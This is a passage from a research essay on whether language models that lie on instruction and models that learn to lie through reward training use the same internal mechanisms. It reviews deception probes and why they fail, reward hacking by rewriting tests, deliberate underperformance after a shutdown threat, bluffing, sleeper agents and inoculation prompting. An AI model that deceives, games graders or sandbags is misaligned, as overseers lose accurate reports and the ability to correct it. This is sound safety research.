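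AUROC = P(s_lie > s_honest) + ½ P(s_lie = s_honest)

Suppose a detector scores three lies at 9, 6 and 3, and three honest answers at 5, 2 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. An AUROC of 1 means that every lie scores higher than every honest answer, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every lie scores lower than every honest answer. AUROC does not depend on the threshold developers set for raising an alarm. With a threshold of 10, this detector would catch no lies, but its AUROC would still be 0.89.

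In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception, with encouraging results. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the method in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026). The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same simple factual statement follows either instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot succeed by checking whether the statement is true. The probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on an evaluation.

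Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set the alarm threshold incorrectly. On a role-playing test, the original probe appeared to catch 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%. The probe is therefore less useful as an alarm than it appeared, but the evidence of shared information remains because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

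The method was also much less consistent on a wider set of tests. When Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It did best where the prompt explicitly told the model to convince a user of something false, and worst where the prompt pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. In one scenario, about the aircraft maker Boeing, truthfulness conflicted with loyalty, and the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive.

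Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for only 2.5%. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the worst AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. They conclude that deception is varied and that developers should build probes for the particular kinds that worry them. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Deception was therefore easy to distinguish from honesty within each of those nine, although some of the probes may have relied on superficial features of the dataset.

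Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar pattern with another kind of detector. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "did you lie?" about their own earlier responses. The lies came from 12 settings. In one, a model that could find the best chess move chose a worse one after reading that it would be shut down if its rating got too high. On the types of lie used in training, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, and more varied training data did not help.

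Surface similarity best predicted where a detector would work on a kind of deception it wasn't trained on. A detector trained on models that denied an ability with ASCII text worked fairly well on the chess games, where models also pretended to be less able. One trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned to recognise denials of ability or agreement with the user instead of deceit in general.

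This is weak evidence that the lies have different mechanisms. The detectors were models answering a question about themselves, not probes of activations, and the models may not have had access to what caused their answers. In another setting, a star beside a wrong option led models to choose it, and they then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's effect, the model is making up a plausible reason without concealing anything.

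Success at this task does not imply a shared mechanism either. The much larger model Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning when asked about lies. Given a good transcript, a capable model, like a human reader, can often detect that an answer contradicts earlier facts without detecting anything about how the answer arose.

Failed transfer is ambiguous for probes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it. A probe may also have learned the wrong thing. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by making truth conflict with obedience. They gave a model a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones.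 On Llama 3.3 70B, all the earlier probes except one scored below 0.5, and the probe trained by the method just described scored 0.170. These probes mostly ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful than the correct answer that broke it.

This could distort a comparison between cases A and B. A model that lies on instruction is obeying its prompt, while one that lies because of reward pressure may be disobeying a request for an accurate report. A probe that partly tracks obedience could fail to transfer between the cases even if the same parts of the network produced both lies.

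Von Klinski and colleagues then showed that a better probe could succeed where others had failed. They tested probes on true and false answers placed after prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a flat-earther. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.438. A new linear probe, whose training data included orders to give wrong answers, scored 0.976, so the information was already available in linear form. Cooney and colleagues used a related control on models trained to deny a secret. One of the probes that failed on these models also failed when a prompt alone produced the same denials.

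There is also some evidence of broad transfer. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, so that a probe trained on one model can be applied to another. Within a family of models, probes trained on one way of eliciting deception had a mean AUROC of 0.873 on another. Transfer between families was less reliable once the researchers controlled for prompt length.

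I find the evidence for some shared information about falsehood fairly strong. A probe's failure to transfer counts against a shared mechanism only after researchers have ruled out a bad probe, and they have rarely done so.

### Which examples are lies?

Some of the labels might also be wrong. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), includes both prompted and trained lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. In one setting, the model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge after a warning that a correct answer would help someone cause harm. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly without the warning. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key in 34% of the examples labelled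 as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A detector that disagreed with these labels might sometimes have been right.

A deliberately wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive. Smith and colleagues studied an earlier version of the same setting, in which the prompt required a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter.

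Role-play creates a similar difficulty. In another test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach, and who has reasons to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping a calm face. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise, and an author who writes a lie for a character is not trying to deceive the reader.

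Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A false answer under the first prompt might therefore be sincere, even though the model would give a different answer without the prompt.

For Luikham's experiment, role-play is probably the bigger concern. The prompts supplied ordinary facts about deliveries and factory accidents, which a model has little reason to reject. But a prompt that assigns the job of compiling safety logs and then mentions heavy fines could read as a request to play an employee who covers things up. The incentive would then work partly as an indirect instruction. Some of the overlap between the two settings might come from the model playing a deceptive character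 in both, and this need not have anything to do with case B.

### A reflex and a plan

Both reports could be false for very different reasons, even if the model represents the truth in both cases. Smith and colleagues adapt their contrast between conditioned and tactical deception from Mitchell and Thompson's (1986) classification of animal deception. A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice would be an example of conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical because it depends on what the opponent will believe. The classification also includes passive deception, which needs no action, as when a stick insect looks like a twig.

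Mitchell and Thompson also separate instinctive responses from learned ones. Smith and colleagues class both as conditioned deception because they see no obvious counterpart to this difference among the stages of a model's training. They ask whether the behaviour now depends on inferences about another mind, so on this point they classify by present causal role rather than causal history.

By default, they expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate, purpose-built mechanisms instead of a universal one. They compare deception with a chess program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. The program may often make a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect this, but the program doesn't need any part that represents discovered attacks, because each one can come out of a separate search.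 Deception could similarly be a pattern that observers recognise in a model's behaviour but that has no single internal cause.

Case B may well be a reflex. Smith and colleagues think this is the likely explanation when reinforcement learning leads a model to alter tests so that its code passes, or to sound convincing to an automatic grader. When a script rewards confident claims of success, the model can earn the reward without representing what the reader will believe. The simplest result might be a habit of claiming success whenever someone asks for a report.

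If case A is a plan to make the reader believe something false, the causal roles differ. On the causal-role view there would then be two mechanisms, and the original puzzle would not arise because we could tell them apart without appealing to training history. But it is far from certain that case A is a plan. A model that obeys an order to say that everything passed may be no more sensitive to the reader than the reflex is. The two cases could then be reflexes with different cues, and they might share the part that produces the false statement.

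Behaviours that differ in level could also share part of their mechanism. For example, a plan and a reflex could both activate the same deceive signal, but the plan would also use a part that represents the reader's beliefs. Whether we count one mechanism or two would then depend, as before, on where we say the mechanism begins.

Behavioural tests can help to tell a plan from a reflex. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what a dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical of its whining at the door. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining works. For the coding assistant, a researcher could mention in the prompt that the reader already has the test log open and can see the failure. A model that lies to mislead would then have little reason to continue, while a reflex would probably produce the same claim of success. For this test to work in case A, the order would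 have to leave the model some choice, as an order to keep the client from finding out about the failure would. An order to state that all tests passed would produce the same sentence whatever the model expected the reader to believe.

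## Does reward training reuse an inherited mechanism?

A deceptive reflex learned through reward training may still rely mostly on abilities the model already had. Before training with a lenient grader, a model can usually represent whether a test passed, write a confident report, and lie when instructed to. Reward training could connect a new cue to these abilities, or it could build a separate mechanism that produces the same false report. Both might result in identical behaviour, so evidence that the mechanism was inherited has to come from the models' internals.

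### What would count as descent

Researchers can compare networks by the positions of their parts, as anatomists do with bodies. Every attention head in a fine-tuned model descends from the head at the same position in the base model, so the question is whether the same heads produce both kinds of lie. Some heads contribute to almost everything a model writes, so a good test also measures the effect of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

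Researchers can also fit a probe before reward training and test whether it still works afterwards. If it does, the model has kept the representation it detects. But the probe can detect only what the old model contained, so it would miss a new representation that reward training had built alongside the old one.

Exchanging parts between models is a more demanding test. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes how to patch activations from a specialised model into its base model while both process the same text. If the base model behaves like the specialised one, its later layers must already be able to respond to the patched activations. The specialised model's earlier layers may still have produced those activations in a new way. In *Weight Patching*, this method supplements the patching of weights by showing where a signal goes after a component writes it.

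### Representations that outlast reward training

Wu and Tang tested whether the directions for three concepts stayed the same through training in the two small models that learned to rewrite their tests. They used sentences about each concept to compute its direction in the original models, in copies trained with reward but without access to the tests, and in copies that had learned to cheat. The "shortcut" sentences described behaviour such as closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets. The "deception" sentences described hiding one's intentions or making flawed work look correct, and the "evaluation awareness" sentences described noticing that one is being tested. In the trained copies, all three directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the original ones.

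Only the shortcut direction closely tracked the cheating. Scores along it separated cheating from other attempts with an AUC of 97.0, where 50 is chance. The control directions, for verbosity, formality and code style, scored between 51 and 57. Scores for deception rose modestly as the models learned to cheat, but the scores of cheating and honest attempts overlapped considerably. Scores for evaluation awareness rose moderately in one model and stayed largely flat in the other. So the models kept their inherited representation of deception, but the cheating, which an observer might well call deceptive, correlated more strongly with the shortcut direction.

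The high cosines are only limited evidence of reuse, because they come from sentences that the models read, not from their own cheating. They were also just as high in the copies that had no chance to cheat. Reward training could have created a new mechanism for cheating without changing any of these directions. When Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the models generated answers in training, the resulting models cheated in 72.3% and 53.4% of test attempts, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% without the intervention. The direction therefore probably contributed to the cheating, but the models could learn to cheat without relying on it much.

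Representations are not always this stable. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that they drifted during reinforcement learning in another coding environment.

The training that Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) describe in *Honesty Is a Race* is closer to case B, because it rewards a claim that nobody checks. A model receives some facts and rules and has to say whether a goal follows from them. It earns b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It earns r for saying that the goal does not follow, but only if it also correctly lists everything that does. Claiming that the goal follows when it does not is a bluff, and it always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the chance that the list is correct, so its average reward is pr.

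One of the models started with p = 0.77. With b = 1 and r = 1.04, an honest attempt is worth about 0.80 on average, and all three training runs at this ratio ended in bluffing. With r = 1.39, an honest attempt is worth 1.07, and every run stayed honest. Just below the break-even point, some runs recovered because the model got better at writing correct lists before bluffing took over.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to this model before reward training and applied it unchanged to ten copies that had learned to bluff. The probe still separated problems where the goal followed from those where it did not, and did so well, with AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99. However, the scores had shifted so far that the original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of the problems where the goal did not follow. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the model no longer represented the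 truth.

In at least 97.5% of the problems where the goal did follow, the bluffing models also said that it did. They had therefore learned to make the same claim whether or not it was true. This matches the toy deceiver's rule in which D forces a claim of success. Under that rule, the inherited K remains, but the report hardly depends on it any more. An instructed liar that reverses K could share this representation with a bluffing model but produce its falsehoods differently.

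Reward training can also make an inherited representation more prominent without making it control the model's behaviour. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a model trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. Properties of the prompt could be read perfectly from the model's activations before this training, and the training changed how prominently the activations were organised around them. But steering along the reorganised direction that represented whose turn it was never switched the model's moves between X and O, at any layer or strength.

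### Deception before the reward

More direct evidence of inheritance would be a deception feature that existed before the training and could produce the trained behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a candidate in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 invented coding answers that cheated on tests. Afterwards, it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have, a behaviour they call tool deception.

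To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They had built this dictionary of 2.1 million features from the base model, before any fine-tuning. One of the 100 features they selected based on activity after the training on cheating responded strongly to conversations in which one character lies to another. Adding this feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o increased tool deception more than adding any other feature except one.

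The original model could therefore already turn this feature into deceptive answers. This is good evidence that the components existed before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model depends on the feature to deceive. The dictionary also biases the result towards inheritance, because it was built from the base model and has no entry for features that later training creates. Wang and colleagues accept that longer training might require other tools.

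The result is more compatible with Wu and Tang's than it first appears. Wu and Tang measured what was active while a model cheated, whereas Wang and colleagues studied how a model trained on cheating answered other questions. Learning to cheat might involve the deception feature only slightly and still make that feature more active in other contexts. The studies also used different models and methods.

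Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples, not with reward. They also studied a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader didn't detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. Its tool deception rose during training, while tool deception fell in a copy with a stricter grader. But they searched for the deception feature only in GPT-4o, so the o3-mini evidence is only behavioural.

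In other experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for inaccurate advice or insecure code and found that the models became misaligned on unrelated questions. They argue that a reward is a single number, so it gives a model far less information than a written example does. If so little information is enough to produce broad misalignment, training may be drawing on "a representation already present in the model". This seems plausible, but they infer it from how easily the behaviour spread and offer it only as a possibility.

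Two other studies started with models that had already picked up some of the behaviour in earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can seed severe cheating for reward once reinforcement learning begins. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the base model already lied in 51% of cases under an incentive, and training that favoured the company did not clearly increase lying. We would expect both results if reward mostly makes existing responses more common. But they are weak evidence about whether the same parts of the network are involved, since reward could favour an old behaviour and still change how the network produces it.

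### The same heads in three fine-tunes

The best evidence about shared positions and exchangeable parts comes from Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. All three models also gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

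For each of the three fine-tunes, Haseeb and Tahir computed a direction from aligned to misaligned responses. They then moved the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this pushed the base model's activations in the misaligned direction. They ranked 368 heads by this effect, and three of the top five were the same in all three fine-tunes. If the rankings were random, the three top fives would share about 368 × (5/368)³, or 0.0009, heads on average. That calculation exaggerates how surprising the overlap is, because some heads are better placed than others to affect the layer where the researchers measured the direction.

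A high rank shows that a head affects a direction, which is not the same as affecting behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir therefore let each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the base model. They compared this with replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads restored to base | Random heads restored to base |
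|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads clearly matter in the finance and sports models. In the medical model, their advantage over random heads is smaller and more than half of the misaligned answers remain, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Each percentage comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts.

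Haseeb and Tahir then exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. They measured S, the target model's preference for a misaligned response over an aligned one, and calculated how much of the original heads' effect the donated heads restored:

R = (S_donor − S_base) / (S_own − S_base)

S_own is the preference with the target's own heads, S_base the preference with base outputs in their place, and S_donor the preference with outputs from another fine-tune. R is 1 if the donor's heads work as well as the target's own, and 0 if they work no better than the base model's. In the finance model, S averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with base outputs and −0.037 with outputs from the medical model. The medical model's outputs therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 lost with base outputs, which gives an R of about 0.58. Haseeb and Tahir averaged R over prompts instead and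 obtained 0.59. In the other five exchanges, the average was between 0.83 and 1.19.

The three models seem to have changed in parallel from one ancestor. They inherited the same heads, and separate training changed what those heads contribute in similar enough ways that one model's version can partly replace another's. The common starting point may explain the similarity, but the three runs also used the same training method and almost the same settings. The exchange tested only preferences between fixed responses, all of which the medical model had written.

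Training may not have changed the shared heads much. A head's output depends on its input, so swapping outputs also carries over the effects of changes in earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not identify which weight changes cause the misalignment.

Other exchanges suggest that much of a model's machinery is still inherited after such changes. When a model writes, it stores the results of processing earlier text in a cache and uses them to produce each new word. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, had base models write answers using caches from fine-tuned models, and fine-tuned models write answers using caches from base models. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none with its own cache, but did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's full cache. Sycophancy also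 transferred, while abilities such as extracting records into a fixed format generally did not. Giving the fine-tuned models the base model's cache mostly removed their misalignment.

Loos and Eberle conclude that this kind of fine-tuning may act like learned steering, which activates behaviour that the base model can already express. In the toy deceiver, this would be a new way of setting D and an old way of responding to it. But both studies of exchange used supervised fine-tuning, and the misalignment they examined is much broader than deception. Their results make it more plausible that case B reuses old parts, but they don't show that reward training works in the same way.

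### Deliberate and unintended misleading

Probes provided some of the early evidence that reward-trained deception might be different. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which reward comes from people's ratings or from something that imitates them. For programming, they rewarded a model if its code passed the two simplest tests, because their human evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests. The training hardly improved the programs, but the share of incorrect programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

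In earlier work, researchers had fine-tuned a "sleeper agent" to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared, and a probe had identified those programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues then tried the same kind of probe on the model trained with human feedback, and their best version did little better than chance. They concluded that misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally can be inherently different from behaviour that researchers induce on purpose.

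That conclusion goes beyond the comparison. The two models had different weights and histories, and only the sleeper agent had a trigger, which the probe might have detected instead of the flaws. Wen and colleagues also counted an answer as misleading if it was wrong and people believed it, whether or not the model represented it as wrong. A 7-billion-weight model that writes a faulty program may have made a mistake, in which case a probe would have no hidden knowledge to find. The sleeper agent also differed from the instructed liar in case A because its behaviour, like the other model's, was built by training.

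Later results on transfer are mixed. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) applied probes for instructed deception to fine-tuned models that deceive without instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes worked on one model and failed on another.

Jayabahu's own study comes closest to a fair comparison between cases A and B. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. In one version, the model learned through reward training to give allies the true value and rivals the false one, without any instruction to do so. In the other, the same base model had no such training, but its prompt included an instruction to deceive rivals.

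At first the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B seemed very different. A probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.000 on conversations with rivals in the reward-trained version and at least 0.985 in the instructed version. Patching activations from a conversation with an ally into one with a rival changed the reward-trained version's answer at least 99% of the time, compared with 50.5% to 61% for the instructed version.

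But the instructed version also lied less reliably, deceiving rivals only 73.5% of the time. Jayabahu therefore turned to Gemma and Qwen models in which both versions lied to every rival and told every ally the truth, and there the difference largely disappeared. The probe's AUROC with rivals was 0.000 for both versions in all eight matched pairs, and patching worked about equally well in both in the pairs where Jayabahu tried it. Three tokens before the answer, however, the AUROC was still 0.12 higher on average in the reward-trained models.

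The AUROC of zero doesn't mean that the models had lost the secret value. With an ally, the model should give the true value as its answer, so a probe fitted only on those conversations cannot distinguish the true value from the required answer. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned to detect the required answer will rank every case backwards. In a variant of the game that also scrambled the answer letters, a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations. Wen and colleagues' result was near chance rather than reversed, so this doesn't explain it, but it is another reason not to infer a different mechanism from a probe's failure.

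Jayabahu says the matched result failed to reproduce a difference but does not prove that the two kinds of deception are equivalent. Each answer was a single character, and the prompt gave the model the fact it had to misreport.

The game also shows that reward does not always produce the same rule. With one set of training settings, Llama learned to tell rivals the opposite of the secret value. With another, it gave rivals the same value every time, which was false about half the time. Two models trained by reward from the same ancestor on the same task can therefore differ in causal role from each other, as well as from an instructed liar.

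### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have swapped parts between a model instructed to lie and a version of the same model that learned to lie through reward training. Luikham varied only the prompt, Haseeb and Tahir swapped parts between models that had learned from examples, and Jayabahu patched activations only within each model.

The experiment could start from a checkpoint that reports test results honestly unless someone orders it not to. Researchers would train one copy with a grader that accepts any confident claim of success, until the copy made false claims without being ordered to. They would train another copy with a grader that runs the tests, to identify changes that any reward training would cause. They would also need to repeat each run, because much can depend on the settings, as Llama's two rules show.

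The two models' lies would have to match. Researchers could select failed tests on which the original model, when given orders, and the reward-trained copy, without orders, make the same false claim equally often, after checking that both represent the failure. The order should ask for a claim of success, because the lenient grader rewards that claim. If it instead asked for the opposite of the result, the models might follow different rules only because their tasks differed.

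Researchers would next find the components that produce the instructed lie in the original model and disable the same components in the reward-trained copy. If the copy stopped lying unprompted but kept its other abilities, that would be strong evidence of reuse. They could also replace the copy's own deceptive signal with the one the original produces when instructed to lie, and calculate R as Haseeb and Tahir did.

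Moving activations between checkpoints can disrupt a model even if the checkpoints work alike. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in a study of arithmetic. It treats the layers before a chosen point as a writer and the layers after it as a reader, and tests all four combinations of writer and reader from two checkpoints. It also transfers activations for an identical input, so that any effect must come from crossing between checkpoints. On 15 pairs of problems, it found no sign that the later training had changed how the model encodes a carried digit.

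The main possibilities would give different patterns:

| What reward training did | Disabling the parts behind instructed lies | Using the instructed signal in the reward-trained copy | Checkpoints during reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected a new cue to the old part | Stops both kinds of lie | Restores most of the effect | The old part stays much the same while a new cue comes to activate it |
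| Modified the old part | Stops or weakens both | May restore only some of the effect | The old part gradually changes what it does |
| Built a separate part | Stops only instructed lies | Has little effect, unless both parts feed the same later layers | A second part develops beside the old one |

Because of the exception in the bottom row, a successful exchange would not be enough by itself to show reuse. Two separately built parts could send similar signals to the same inherited layers, so each could replace the other. Disabling the old part and following the checkpoints would help rule this out.

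Swaps of this kind are feasible in models trained with reinforcement learning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes swaps in both directions between a trained 8-billion-weight model and its original while they generated full responses. The researchers swapped only the part of the activations that separates the model's thinking and non-thinking modes. Putting the original's values into the trained model lowered its accuracy by 11.7 percentage points more than the same swap in a comparison part of the activations. The study was about reasoning, but the same method could be used to measure false reports.

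The starting checkpoint limits which histories the experiment can find. Researchers can use a checkpoint that already lies on command to test whether reward training reuses, modifies or bypasses the existing part. To find parallel change, they would have to start earlier, with a model that cannot yet lie on command, and train one copy to follow orders and another with the lenient grader.

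## Does origin matter once the present mechanism is known?

Suppose researchers ran this experiment and worked out exactly how the reward-trained assistant produces its false reports. Learning whether reward training created the parts involved or reused existing ones could still change their predictions of what the assistant will do next a great deal, because nobody has a complete description of a large model. If they had one, knowing this history would not improve their predictions.

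### Why a complete description makes history redundant

Let S be the complete present state of a model, including its weights and any stored memory, and let x be its input. H is its history, and B is some behaviour, such as a false report. Then

P(B | S, x, H) = P(B | S, x)

The two sides are equal because the history H can affect the report B only through the state S it left behind. The same weights typed in by hand would therefore produce the same false reports. Philosophers say that S "screens off" H from B.

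The same is true of later training. Any hidden tendency a model has to pick up bad habits from a careless grader also depends on its present state. If we knew that state and every detail of the coming training, including its random choices, knowing the model's earlier history would not help us predict the result.

In practice, researchers have only a partial description, R, which might consist of some probe scores and a few hundred test answers. Many different states fit R, so a forecast has to average over them:

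P(B | R, x, H) = Σ P(B | S, x) P(S | R, H)

The sum runs over every state that fits R, and we assume that the choice of input gives no further information about the state. The history appears only in the last term, where it affects how likely each state is. It changes the forecast if it gives more probability to states that behave differently from the others.

### Two models that pass the same probe

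The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model can produce false reports through one of two arrangements. A gated arrangement acts only when the model is given an order, while an open one can act whenever someone asks for a report. Without an order, gated models mislead in 1% of their reports and open models in 50%.

Model A learned from false reports that its prompts had ordered, and 5% of models with this history are open. Model B learned from a lenient grader, and 60% of models with that history are open. Researchers run a probe on ordinary reports from both models, and it raises no alarm. Gated models pass this test 95% of the time, and open models pass it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is open after passing is

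P(open | pass, H) = P(pass | open) P(open | H) / [P(pass | open) P(open | H) + P(pass | gated) P(gated | H)]

For model A, this is 0.40 × 0.05 / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.02. For model B, it is 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40), or about 0.39. The chance of a misleading report is then about 2% for model A and 20% for model B, although both passed the same probe.

Suppose the researchers next run a more demanding swap test, which 99% of gated models and only 1% of open ones pass. If its errors are independent of the probe's, the estimates almost meet:

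| What the researchers know, apart from the history | Model A misleads without an order | Model B misleads without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 30.4% |
| It passed the probe | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| It passed the probe and the swap test | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| It is gated | 1.0% | 1.0% |

History matters less as the description improves, and stops mattering once the researchers know the arrangement. The example simply assumes that training on ordered falsehoods produces open arrangements less often. Some recent experiments have tested a similar assumption.

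### The same outputs with and without a request

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an instruction asking for that behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that passed the one test shown in each problem by hard-coding its answer. One version of the training data paired these programs with prompts that only described the problems. Other versions used the same programs, but the prompts also asked for code that would work only on the given test.

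When tested without a request to cheat, the models trained with such a request cheated less and wrote more correct programs than the model trained without it. With two of the four requests, the model did better than it had before training, even though every program in the training data cheated. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts alone does not explain the result.

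Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It did this much less when every training example began by telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed after training, so the prompt had mainly limited how far the behaviour spread. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the flaws, did not reduce the harmful answers.

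Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable prompt makes the bad output less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability p. Training on an example of that answer pushes up the log odds of giving it in proportion to 1 − p. To use invented numbers, if a request for that answer raises p from 0.02 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.10, so any part of the change that carries over to prompts without the request is likely to be smaller too. This explanation fits another of Wichers and colleagues' results. In four of the five cases they checked, requests that drew more bad behaviour from the untrained model also tended to give better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

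It is probably not the whole explanation. Riché and Warncke (*Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026) attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. A model may associate what it learns with that prompt, whatever the prompt means.

For the coding assistant, these results suggest that what a model learns does not depend only on the bad outputs in its training data. A model trained on falsehoods it was told to produce can learn to obey such orders, while a model trained on the same falsehoods without the order can learn to lie by default. The selected-effect and causal-role views would then both distinguish the two models, because training rewarded different things in each and, as a result, different conditions now trigger the false report.

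### Inoculation under reward

Both of those studies used written examples. In reinforcement learning, the comparison is less controlled because the model writes its own outputs, and a prompt that permits cheating may change how soon it cheats. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other situations. A prompt that presented cheating as acceptable during training largely prevented this wider misalignment.

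Jose and Stastny found the same effect when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong and gave it hints about ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more willing to do things like frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. Models given an inoculation prompt while they learned to cheat scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention a replication in which Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work in which the protection was only partial. The effect seems real but unreliable when models are trained with reward.

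Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards, the model described cheating in positive terms, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more favourably. When Jose and Stastny then rewarded it for cheating without an inoculation prompt, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

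A developer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have made the wrong forecast. The tendency to become misaligned must already have been in the weights, but the tests of belief did not reveal it. Knowing the history would not have been enough either, because the researchers knew exactly which documents they had used and had reason to expect them to protect against misalignment. History improves a forecast only if we have some idea what that kind of history usually produces.

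### What brings the behaviour back

Inoculation often leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, where certain prompts can trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could make their inoculated models misaligned. In an experiment especially relevant to instructed deception, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt telling it to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. When they then asked it about other subjects with the training prompt in place, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

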